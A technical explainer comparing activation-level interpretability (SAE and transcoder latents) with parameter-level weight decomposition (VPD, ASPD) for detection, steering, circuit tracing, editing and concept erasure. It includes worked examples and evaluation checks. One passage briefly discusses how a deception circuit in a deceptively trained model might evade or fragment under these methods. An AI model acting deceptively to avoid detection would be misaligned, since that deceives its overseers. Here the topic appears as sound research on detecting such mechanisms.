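Suppose a team wants a warning whenever a conversation turns to explosives. It needs a signal that takes little compute and is available while the model is still generating text. A latent of an SAE or a transcoder fits this well, because calculating it takes one dot product with the current activation, an offset and a threshold. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to Stack Exchange tags and found that some latents in a nine-billion-parameter model follow a topic fairly closely.

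VPD's importance values are less suitable. They come from its large importance transformer, which also reads later tokens, so a token's value can change as the text continues. Computing a subcomponent's activation takes as little compute as computing a latent, but a subcomponent can activate where it isn't important. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a query subcomponent that responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is". An alarm based on its activation would also go off for "she is".

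Latents can also reveal information that isn't in the text yet. In Hanna and Ameisen's study, latents for "accountant" were active before the model had written the word. An alarm only needs the information to be present, so it matters little whether the model goes on to use it. The more serious alternative to latents is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations. A probe is worth trying first if a team already has good labels. Latents are more useful when the team doesn't know in advance what to look for.

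### Steering

Latents are also well suited to temporary changes, because a team can switch the intervention on for one conversation and off for the next. But prompting did better than latents in the benchmarks described earlier, so latents make most sense when a prompt fails or when the aim is to test what a latent does.

Hanna and Ameisen used steering in the second way. They strengthened latents that promote a specific word while Qwen-3 models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the word, and the larger ones sometimes built a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". But few continuations contained the word, adapted to it and stayed coherent all at once, and the results were sensitive to the strength of the intervention.

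### Tracing how one answer was produced

An attribution graph is the usual way to trace how a model produced an answer. Its nodes are the parts of the model active on one prompt, and each edge estimates how much one part directly contributed to another. Hanna and Ameisen used these graphs to test whether a model selects a word before writing the words that lead up to it.

One definition of latent planning requires an internal representation that causes the model both to produce a particular word later and to write a context that suits the word. One test prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer, "accountant", takes "an", so a model that hasn't already selected the noun can produce the right article only by chance.

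All five models were right more than 80% of the time when the correct article was "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well on "an", and the two smallest always predicted "a". In a typical graph for the largest model, a latent for accountants activated latents that promote an article, and these raised the probability of "an".

The researchers then tested the graphs by intervening in the models:

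- Where a model had chosen correctly, they set the latents for the planned noun to zero. This lowered the probability of the right article in the "an" cases.
- Where a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the same latents by five. This raised the probability of "an" a great deal, while multiplying random latents did not help.
- They repeated the interventions with the other latents frozen, so that the noun latents could affect only the output directly. The effects were much weaker, which suggests that the article latents in between do some of the work.

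When "a" was correct, the interventions had little effect, presumably because the models choose "a" by default. The noun latents also carried only a small share of the total influence in the graphs. The evidence that they matter for "an" is still good, because the interventions changed the original model's behaviour.

Rhyming couplets gave a more mixed result. The researchers weakened the latents for the rhyme at the end of a first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The largest model then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. But the rest of the line did not lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and had the steered model fill it in again, the model produced the new rhyme no more often after the line written under steering than after the original line. The models therefore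 met the first condition for planning but met the second only weakly or not at all. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with an earlier study by Lindsey and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku met both.

### The pronoun circuit in VPD's model

Bushnaq and colleagues traced a similar choice through the weights of their small model. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for a small set of subcomponents that keeps "her" likely even under adversarial masks, and found a set of 150. They calculated each edge between subcomponents by multiplying how sensitive the receiving subcomponent is to the sending one, how active the sending one is, and the sending one's causal importance. They blocked all paths through other subcomponents so that each edge shows only a direct effect.

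Two routes contribute most to "her". One starts at "princess" and passes through the first MLP, where a subcomponent responds to female names and texts about women, among other things. Attention in the last layer then carries this information to the position of "lost". When the researchers removed the subcomponent that writes it there, the model's top prediction changed to "his". The other route starts at "lost" and passes through an MLP subcomponent for verbs and then one that makes a pronoun more likely.

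The researchers also searched without adversarial masks and found just six subcomponents, almost exactly the main members of the two routes. Running the model with only those six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the original. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce "her", but they do not suppress other parts of the model that make other words more likely.

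Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that searches without an adversary probably make circuits look too simple in other methods too. They tested this only on their own decomposition, but the concern is reasonable, because a search that rewards a high probability for one word can discard parts that lower it. The same concern applies to their larger graph. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, compared with 1.000 when only the graph's 150 subcomponents are left on and 0.443 under adversarial masks. A search that rewarded matching the original probability would better test whether the graph explains the model's uncertainty.

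Transcoder graphs are currently the practical choice for a model with billions of parameters. VPD is worth the effort on a small model when the goal is to find which weights produced the answer.

### Why an attribution graph cannot compute the answer

An attribution graph records how much the model's parts influenced each other on one input. A computational graph also contains the rules for calculating each part from the others, so you can run it on a new input. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their own graphs are attribution graphs, and that nobody could use them to calculate the model's output without the model itself.

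For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 3) and receives a = 2 and b = 2, so its output is 1. A small increase in either input raises the output by the same amount, so the sensitivity is 1 and each edge has the value 2 × 1 = 2. Removing a lowers the output from 1 to 0, a smaller drop than the 2 its edge suggests, because ReLU does not go below zero. The two edges also aren't enough to work out the output for a = 4 and b = 1, because the graph contains neither the offset nor the ReLU.

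In a transcoder graph, edges give the exact influence of one latent on another's input, as long as the attention patterns and rescaling factors stay as they were on that prompt. The graph therefore shows what attention moved but not why the model attended where it did. VPD's edges, by contrast, pass through the original nonlinearities, so they hold only for small changes. Like APD's gradient estimates, they are less reliable where a softmax gives nearly all its weight to one token.

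A team can still run a model with either method. Transcoders provide a replacement model, and VPD uses the original model with masked weights. To check a graph, the team should make the changes it suggests in one of these models or in the unmodified model. Hanna and Ameisen did this for couplets. Their graphs could not show why the model attended to the end of the first line, so they intervened on latents that mark the end of a line and found that these latents attract the model's attention.

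### Explaining attention

Parameter-level methods have their clearest advantage here, because the weights that produce queries and keys determine where a model attends. An ordinary transcoder replaces only MLPs. (Activation-level methods for attention do exist, including the one by He and colleagues, but Bushnaq and colleagues argue that none has dealt satisfactorily with computations spread over several heads.)

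With VPD, the score that a head gives an earlier token splits into a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. Each pair contributes

(v_Q · x) × s × (v_K · y)

Here x is the activation at the current token, y is the activation at the earlier one, and v_Q and v_K are the directions that the two subcomponents read. The number s depends only on the weights, the head and the distance between the tokens. One pair of subcomponents can therefore act in every head of a layer, with a different s in each.

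Suppose both dot products equal 1. At a distance of one token, s is 3 in head A and 1.5 in head B, and at long distances it is zero in both. Softmax turns a score advantage of 3 into about 20 times as much attention, and an advantage of 1.5 into about 4.5 times as much. Head A appears to specialize in attending to the previous token, while head B appears to favor it mildly. Removing the query subcomponent sets the pair's contribution to zero in both heads, so neither head favors the previous token any more.

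In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, the previous-token pair consists of the largest of the 15 query subcomponents and the largest of the 48 key subcomponents in use in its layer. The pair's s is high at short distances in several heads. The researchers removed the query subcomponents one at a time. Removing the one in this pair sharply lowered attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any of the others had no visible effect on average attention.

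Removing the whole query subcomponent is a fairly imprecise test, because that subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and some common words. This second pair draws attention to the last boundary in the text, at a different range in each head. The collapse described earlier is better evidence, because in that test the researchers subtracted only the previous-token pair's contribution to the attention scores.

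The researchers are less sure why the model spreads this job over several heads. The heads seem to read mostly different information from the earlier token, so together they might copy more than a single head could, but the researchers call this evidence weak.

### A known circuit, recovered from the weights of GPT-2

*Weights Read and Write Features* tests ASPD on a circuit that other researchers had already mapped head by head. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". Some heads in the circuit detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name.

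ASPD found pieces of the weights for several of these steps. In a head that detects repeated tokens, one output piece is active on repeated names. In an induction head, a query piece for names works together with a key piece for tokens that follow names, and removing both suppresses the head's usual attention pattern. The output pieces of these two heads are among the strongest contributors to two value pieces in an S-inhibition head, and those value pieces respond more strongly when a name is repeated. Subtracting one query piece and one key piece from the S-inhibition head's weights greatly reduced its attention at the position that matters.

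ASPD's training did not use the known circuit, but the researchers knew which heads to examine. Finding the right pieces inside a known head is easier than finding an unknown circuit among 442,368 pieces. The pieces they found also matched the known circuit incompletely. In the induction head, the relevant piece represents any token after a name, while the known mechanism depends on the token after "John" specifically. The researchers only partly understand several other pieces.

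The edits show that the selected pieces control attention. A stricter test would remove the same pieces and measure how often the model still answers "Mary" across many prompts and how much its predictions on other text change.

### Permanent weight edits

A parameter-level method is worth trying when the goal is a lasting change and either labelled examples are scarce or someone needs to know why the edit works. In the emoticon experiment, LoRA did better when there were plenty of examples, and it needs no decomposition. The emoticon and German edits were both made on the 67-million-parameter model. For larger models, the only parameter-level evidence comes from ASPD's edits of single matrices.

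### Finding what fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, for example to make it a better assistant. Comparing activations or weights before and after fine-tuning could help to find out what changed, but each comparison misses something the other can show. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and fine-tuning changes the 2 to a 4. For an input of 1, the activations change from 2 and 6 to 4 and 12, so they differ after both layers although only the first layer's weight changed. Comparing the weights immediately shows where the change is, but in a real model it doesn't show which texts the model now handles differently or what the difference is.

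Activation-level methods are more developed for comparing two models. Researchers have used crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on the activations of both models at once, to look for concepts that chat training introduced. A latent that is strong in only one model may indicate a difference. *Weights Read and Write Features* suggests combining this approach with ASPD to find which mechanisms changed. It calls the idea "parameter diffing" but leaves it to future work. Until someone tries it, a team should use an activation-level comparison to find candidate behaviours and subtract one model's weights from the other's to see which matrices changed most.

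### Predicting behaviour on new data

Bushnaq and colleagues expect parameter-level explanations to generalise better, but the evidence so far is a few individual cases. In one, from their study of how the model closes brackets, an explanation of one prediction led them to guess another correctly. The model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". The subcomponents involved in attention did not seem to depend on the comma, so the researchers checked whether the model would also predict ">" directly after "u". It did, but with a probability of only 0.119.

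The pronoun circuit gave similar results. The six subcomponents found for "princess" also produce "her" when the sentence is about a "lady". Under random masks, however, the probability of "her" is only 0.275 for "lady", compared with 0.969 for "princess". For "The prince lost", a separate search found six subcomponents that produce "his", and those on the route from "prince" are active in both male and female contexts. This suggested that the model predicts "his" unless something indicates a woman. The model did predict "his" when the researchers ran the princess sentence with the six subcomponents found for "prince".

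Such cases show that a decomposition can suggest good hypotheses, but Hanna and Ameisen's graphs did that too. To compare the two kinds of method, a team could train each explanation on one type of text, such as English news, and then measure its loss on another, such as computer code. It could also ask people to use each explanation to predict the model's answers to new prompts. Without such results, the team should choose whichever method can be applied to its model and test every prediction on the model itself.

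### Mechanisms that are active almost everywhere

A reader of the VPD work raised an objection that applies to nearly every task above. These methods look for parts that matter on few tokens, but the most important mechanisms may matter on many. The reader's examples were circuits for a deceptive character who tries not to get caught and for reasoning about how to achieve an outcome. Such circuits might be active on about one token in 10,000 of ordinary training text, but much more often in a model that later training had made deceptive. The reader saw no clear solution, but thought sparse explanations of small transformers might still exist because the world those models describe is fairly sparse.

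The previous-token pair provides part of an answer, because VPD found its two subcomponents even though they are important on nearly every token. VPD's penalties discourage frequent use but don't rule it out. If the frequency penalty is calculated over a full batch of about 32,800 tokens, a subcomponent with an importance of 1 on a single token incurs a penalty of 0.0003 for that use. One that is needed on 96.7% of tokens incurs about 0.0017 per use, nearly six times as much. VPD will still keep it if removing it would damage the output enough.

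The penalty also favors splitting a common mechanism into pieces for different contexts. This works only if the contexts differ in the inputs the pieces receive, because unneeded pieces must be removable. A general mechanism for deception might appear as one piece for emails and another for code without anyone noticing that they belong together.

SAEs and transcoders have no frequency penalty of this kind. When the number of active latents is fixed at 32 per token, each active latent takes one of the 32 places, whether it is active at every token or only rarely. But a larger dictionary can still encourage splitting, as the transcoder results showed.

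After finding a common part, someone still has to understand it, and the texts on which it is active don't help much. The researchers could understand the previous-token pair because its effect depends on distance, which they could read from the weights. Another common subcomponent, in the last attention layer, was essential for closing brackets, but apparently only because it keeps activations at their usual size. A part can therefore be important on many tokens without doing anything sophisticated.

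Evaluations can miss this problem if they leave out frequently active parts. The overlap scores in *Weights Read and Write Features* cover only parts active on between one token in 20,000 and one in 1,000, which excludes the previous-token pair because it is active far more often. A team worried about a general mechanism should report the most frequently active parts separately and study them by intervention.

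Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts to save computation. The set should include both texts on which the suspected mechanism is active and similar texts on which it isn't, such as deceptive answers and honest ones. If the mechanism is active on every text, the data can't be used to distinguish it from everything else that is always active.

### Methods by task

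The last column gives the largest models in the work described here, with a note where a developer has not disclosed a model's size.

| Task and question | Method to try first | Main evidence | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept: is this information present now? | Activation-level, or a probe if labels exist | Latents follow topics and can show a planned word early | Qwen-3, 14 billion parameters |
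| Steering: can we change this conversation? | A prompt, then activation-level | Strengthening latents changes articles and rhymes | Qwen-3, 14 billion |
| Tracing one answer: which parts led to it? | Activation-level for large models, parameter-level for small ones | Planning graphs with interventions; VPD's pronoun circuit | Activation-level: Claude 3.5 Haiku (undisclosed), Qwen-3 (14 billion). Parameter-level: GPT-2 small (124 million) |
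| Explaining attention: why does the model look there? | Parameter-level | One query–key pair acts across several heads; ASPD finds parts of a known circuit | GPT-2 small, 124 million |
| Permanent edits: which weights should we change? | LoRA with many examples, parameter-level with few | Emoticon and German edits | 67 million for predictions; one matrix of Qwen-3-8B for local effects |
| Fine-tuning: what is different now? | Activation-level, plus the difference between the weights | Crosscoders on chat models | No parameter-level demonstration |
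| New data: what will the model do there? | Neither has a clear lead | Individual correct guesses about brackets and pronouns | 67 million for those guesses |

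## Combine the two kinds of explanation without confusing them

Latents can show what information a model has, and pieces of its weights can show how it uses that information, so a good account of one behaviour may need both. The risk is moving a label, location, contribution or score from one kind of explanation to the other without checking that it still applies. Five such mistakes are easy to make, and each has a fairly simple check.

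### Labelling a piece by the latent that is active with it

The quickest way to label a piece of a weight matrix is to copy the label of a latent that is active on the same tokens, but that label may only describe when the piece is active, not what it does. For example, a piece of an MLP matrix that is usually active together with a latent for French would be labeled "French", even if it only keeps activations at their usual size when the text is French.

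This is a particular problem for pieces that are active almost everywhere. For almost any latent, one would expect the query subcomponent behind attention to recent tokens to be active about 97% of the time that the latent is active. A team should therefore compare the overlap with how often the piece is active overall.

Even an unusually large overlap is only a correlation. Joshi and colleagues sort causal evidence into three levels. Automatic labels belong to the lowest, because a label that predicts when a latent is active doesn't confirm what the latent causes. They also cite a study in which automatic labels scored well even on random structure. Changing a part and measuring the average effect over a set of prompts gives second-level evidence. The third level concerns what would have happened on a particular prompt if something had been changed.

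A piece may need two labels of its own, one for what it reads and one for what it writes. In GPT-2 small, *Weights Read and Write Features* describes a piece of the layer 7 MLP's input matrix that is active around the broadcasters NBC, ABC and Fox. The piece of the output matrix it interacts with most is active on news more broadly, and is linked to later latents for news, papers and tabloids. Giving all these parts the same label would hide the step from particular broadcasters to news in general.

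Transcoder latents can have the same mismatch. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent in Gemma-2-2B that is active on "on" and certain verbs but mainly makes the model write phrases such as "the basis of".

### The read and write tests

One can check whether a latent and a piece belong together by measuring the write and read effects described earlier. The write effect is how a later latent changes when the piece is removed, and the read effect is how the piece's importance changes when an earlier latent is removed.

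Suppose a matrix is the sum of two pieces. The first reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 2), and the second reads (0, 1) and writes (1, 0). The input (3, 1) gives the output (1, 6). A later latent reads (0, 1) with an offset of −1, so its activation is 5. Removing the first piece changes the output to (1, 0) and makes the latent inactive, so the first piece's write effect is 5. Removing the second piece changes the output to (0, 6) and leaves the latent's activation at 5, so the second piece's write effect is zero, even though both pieces are active on this input.

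There are too many pairs to test one by one, so *Weights Read and Write Features* estimates write effects by multiplying the amount the piece contributes by the overlap between its write direction and the latent's read direction. In the example, the estimate is 3 × 2 = 6 instead of 5 because it ignores the latent's threshold. The paper also averages the estimate only over tokens on which the latent is active, so it can miss a piece that keeps the latent inactive. Such estimates are good for choosing candidates, but a team should then remove the piece and measure the result.

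For the read test, suppose an earlier latent has the value 3 and writes in the direction (1, 0). Removing it changes the input from (3, 1) to (0, 1), so the first piece now reads 0 instead of 3. If that piece's importance also falls from 1 to 0, the read effect is 1. In VPD, the importance network's prediction may be wrong here because the activations are unlike those it was trained on. It helps to report the change in the amount read as well, because that measurement doesn't depend on the network.

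The read test can be circular with ASPD, which learns latents and pieces jointly. Each piece is active exactly when its latent is, so removing that latent always switches the piece off, regardless of what the piece reads. The test provides evidence only if the latents come from a separately trained SAE, like the one in the paper's editing experiments.

### Editing the weights where a test located a fact

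The best layer for reading a fact from a model's activations may not be the best layer to edit to change that fact. For example, even if an activation test shows that information about the Eiffel Tower's location is strongest in layer 16, editing the weights of another layer may be a better way to change the model's answer about where the tower is.

The standard test is causal tracing. A model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this probability to 0.001. Researchers then rerun the noisy prompt while restoring the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring MLP layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information those activations contain about the fact.

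In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared causal tracing with editing on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They edited the model with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much that answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

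At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13. In most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

These figures are less striking than they look because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain once that layer was accounted for. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The finding therefore doesn't depend on ROME's high scores, though it was tested only on short factual prompts and two models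 of at most six billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add. Suppose a model is asked where the Space Needle is, and it answers "Seattle" if the layers' contributions sum to a positive number and "Rome" if the sum is negative. Layer 16 adds 3 and the others add nothing, so tracing identifies layer 16. An edit that makes layer 6 add −5 changes the sum to −2, and the model answers "Rome". The edit works even though layer 6 contained nothing about the Space Needle. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited weights stored the fact.

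Later results are mixed:

- **Sensitivity to wording.** *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how a prompt about the Eiffel Tower was worded. These are individual examples, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to edit a single layer.
- **Diffusion language models.** These models fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing success across layers and found a correlation of 0.98 for a model called LLaDA but only 0.33 for one called Dream.
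- **A multimodal model.** *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited Gemma 3 and got better results on four of five measures with layers chosen by tracing than with the last three layers. Three of the four gains were below half a point.

The 0.98 shows that tracing and editing favour the same layers overall. It doesn't contradict the −0.13 from Hase and colleagues, which concerns whether tracing a particular fact predicts how well editing a given layer will work for that fact. The Gemma 3 comparison is also a fairly easy test for tracing, because the last layer was the one place where ROME did poorly on GPT-J. A fixed choice of earlier layers would be a stronger baseline.

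Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, selects the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. That may be a reasonable starting point, but researchers can check it by editing several places, including some that tracing did not select, and comparing the results on facts that were not used to make the choice. The same check applies to VPD, because high causal importance shows that the output depends on a subcomponent, but another subcomponent may be easier to edit.

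### Using latents to erase a concept from the weights

Activation-level methods can still guide weight edits if one measures how the weights relate to a latent. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* to make models forget concepts such as Harry Potter, golf and uranium. Their method, PISCES, uses SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

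An MLP's output is the sum of one vector per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, so we can apply the SAE's encoder matrix to each neuron's vector separately. Suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and 1, and their vectors score 1.5 and 0.2 on the latent for Harry Potter. The total is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.2, of which 3.0 comes from the first neuron. This calculation identifies the weights that write the concept, not just neurons that are active at the same time.

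PISCES works in four steps:

1. Find latents whose write directions raise or lower the probability of words related to the concept, and check them by hand.
2. Select the neurons whose vectors score highly on those latents.
3. Express each selected vector in terms of the SAE's latents and set the concept's latents to negative values.
4. Rebuild the vectors and put them back into the model.

The researchers erased eleven concepts from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and compared PISCES with four other methods. RMU fine-tunes the model, focusing on its activations, ELM trains a low-rank update, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit the weights to change individual facts. The researchers tried 100 combinations of settings for each method, concept and model. The table gives accuracy after erasure as a percentage of the original model's, for Gemma and then Llama. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge. For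 the last column, the researchers trained the edited model on text about the concept, excluding passages that answered the test questions.

| Method | Erased concept (lower is better) | Similar topics | MMLU | Erased concept after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3, 7.7 | 84.1, 87.6 | 97.2, 99.4 | 51.5, 65.4 |
| RMU | 21.8, 8.3 | 77.2, 86.7 | 92.3, 99.3 | 79.4, 93.2 |
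| ELM | 15.0, 21.2 | 53.9, 71.1 | 89.3, 98.2 | 85.4, 103.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.1, 24.5 | 38.0, 58.7 | 56.9, 92.8 | 52.1, 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5, 73.6 | 40.1, 77.2 | 57.0, 80.7 | 79.5, 102.3 |

PISCES has the best overall balance, but its lead is uneven. On Llama, it is nearly tied with RMU until retraining, when the RMU model recovers almost all of the targeted knowledge. On Gemma, MEMIT resists retraining about as well as PISCES but destroys much of the model's other knowledge. Even with PISCES, more than half of the original accuracy comes back after retraining, so calling the knowledge "erased" overstates the result.

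The results also depended on how well the latents matched the concept, because this method can only erase a concept that the SAE has learned. Across the eleven concepts on Gemma, closer matches went with lower accuracy on the erased concept (a correlation of −0.72). Erasure worked well for golf and baseball, which had clear latents, but not for uranium, which lacked them.

### Reconstruction error hidden in a weight-level account

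Rebuilding a neuron's vector from an SAE also puts the SAE's reconstruction error into the model. In the earlier SAE example, the vector was (3, 1) and its reconstruction was (2.8, 0.6), all from one latent. Setting that latent to zero and rebuilding gives (0, 0), while subtracting the latent's contribution from the original vector gives (0.2, 0.4). The first edit therefore removes the part of the vector that the SAE did not reconstruct, along with the concept.

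Gur-Arieh and colleagues rebuilt only the most relevant vectors because small errors can add up and damage unrelated abilities. The model also tended to score lower on MMLU when a concept required more latents (a correlation of −0.64), which they think is probably due to accumulated error. But with only eleven concepts, the correlation could have other causes, such as some concepts being broader than others.

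The same error can go unnoticed even when no one edits the model. Suppose an MLP raises the score of the word "her" by 6, and its transcoder's latents account for 5. A researcher finds the MLP weights most closely related to those latents and presents them as the explanation of the whole 6. The transcoder missed 1 of the 6, and that part may depend on entirely different weights. The explanation still looks complete because parameter-level accounts usually start from parts that sum to the network's weights, but here the researcher selected the weights using the transcoder.

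To expose this, researchers can keep the transcoder's error as a separate term and report its size on each input. They can then run the model with the transcoder in place of the MLP, once with the error added back and once without it. If the answer changes, the explanation leaves out part of the computation that affects the answer. A small average error isn't enough, because the error varies between inputs and could be large on the texts under study.

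### Counting one mechanism twice

A graph that contains both kinds of part can show the same computation twice. If the MLP above appears once as transcoder latents and once as VPD subcomponents, the graph might show the latents raising the score of "her" by 5 and the subcomponents raising it by 6. The apparent total is 11, although the MLP raises the score by only 6. To check for double counting, one can add up all the direct contributions to a node, including any error, and compare the total with the node's actual value.

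The parts can also lie in sequence on the same path. Suppose an SAE latent for women activates a subcomponent that raises the score of "her" by 4. Removing either part or both lowers the score by 4, so adding the two separate effects would incorrectly give 8.

Removing both parts is a useful check, but it can mislead when two separate parts are both necessary. The neuron from the previous section computes ReLU(a + b − 3), so it outputs 1 when a and b are both 2. Removing a, b or both gives zero, even though a and b are different mechanisms. The read test separates the two cases, because removing the latent for women lowers what the subcomponent reads, while removing a doesn't affect b.

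The simplest way to avoid double counting is to use one kind of method for each computation. SAE latents can represent the information in the residual stream, and pieces of the weights can represent the steps that change it. The GPT-2 example about news uses latents for broadcasters before the MLP, weight pieces inside it, and latents for newspapers after it.

### Weight links between transcoder latents

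The dot products that connect transcoder latents can also bring weights into an explanation. But many of them are uninformative, because two latents can have overlapping directions without ever being active on the same text.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore consider only links that are much stronger than the rest. Their method, WeightLens, uses these links to predict which tokens activate a latent. It then runs each predicted token through the model on its own and keeps only those that activate the latent. WeightLens labeled 58.8% of latents in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the others probably depend on context, which a single-token test can't capture.

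They also compared weight links with an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". A layer 20 latent in Gemma-2-2B is active on "all", and two of its strong links to earlier latents appeared in both the weights and the graph. The strongest earlier latent, in layer 18, responds directly to the word "all" and passes that signal on. The comparison shows how to check such links, though the researchers acknowledge that one prompt can't show that they hold in general.

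Other strong links in the same model were misleading:

- By weights alone, the tokens most strongly linked to the layer 20 latent were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it.
- A latent for insects that live on plants had a strong link to one for questions and FAQ pages.
- A latent for Python plotting code had a plausible link to one for "plots" and "plotted", but neither word activated it in isolation. The link may be real and require context, so the single-token test can also reject good links.

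Requiring both parts to be active together filters out some of these links. *Weights Read and Write Features* does this for pieces of the weights by multiplying two numbers. The first is the sending piece's average contribution over all tokens, counted as zero where the receiving piece is inactive. The second is the overlap between the direction the sender writes and the direction the receiver reads. Two pieces that are never active together score zero, even if their overlap is 2. If the overlap is 0.5 and the sender contributes 4 on the 10% of tokens where both are active, the average contribution is 0.4 and the score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

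This and a similar correction for transcoders both depend on the texts used for the average. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that the corrected values often differ greatly from the raw ones. A high score is therefore a reason to test a link by intervention. Confirming a link in the transcoder doesn't show that the original MLP makes the same connection.

### Carrying a score from one part to another

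Scores can be misapplied in the same way as labels. The intruder test depends only on when a piece is active, and in ASPD the latent determines that. ASPD's intruder score of 68% on GPT-2 therefore measures its latents. Replacing every piece with a random matrix while keeping the encoder would not change the score.

A simple check is therefore to shuffle the pieces' read and write directions and recalculate the score. If the score doesn't change, it doesn't describe the weights. The meaning match from the earlier comparison should pass this check, because it depends on which output latent each piece affects.

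Pieces that do well on one test may not do well on another. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, the sum requirement that lowered the PD Transcoder's intruder score on GPT-2 also raised its meaning match from 0.94 to 1.14, though the rise is within the margin of error. A team should therefore measure each score on the part it wants to describe.

### A procedure for linking latents and pieces

1. **Keep two labels.** Label each latent by the texts on which it is active, and each piece by what it reads and writes. Do this separately, so that neither label influences the other.
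2. **Choose candidate pairs.** Use overlap between directions and joint activity to make a shortlist, and allow for pieces that are active almost everywhere.
3. **Link them by intervention.** Use the read test for latents before the matrix and the write test for latents after it. Compare the effects with those of removing random parts of similar size. If the aim is to edit the model, test several places to edit as well.
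4. **Repeat the test on held-out text.** Among the 600 million possible pairs for one GPT-2 matrix, even one chance link per million would produce 600 false links. The new text should include cases where only one of the two parts is active.
5. **Report disagreements.** Count the pairs that fall into each cell of the table below, including those that don't fit the explanation.

| | Removing one changes the other | Removing one has little effect on the other |
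|---|---|---|
| Labels agree | Good evidence of a link | The two may be active together for some other reason |
| Labels differ | The piece may transform the information, or a label may be wrong | No evidence of a link |

The pairs with different labels and a strong effect deserve the closest look. For example, a team that kept only pairs with matching labels would discard the broadcaster and news pieces in GPT-2, and so lose the step where the model turns one kind of information into another.
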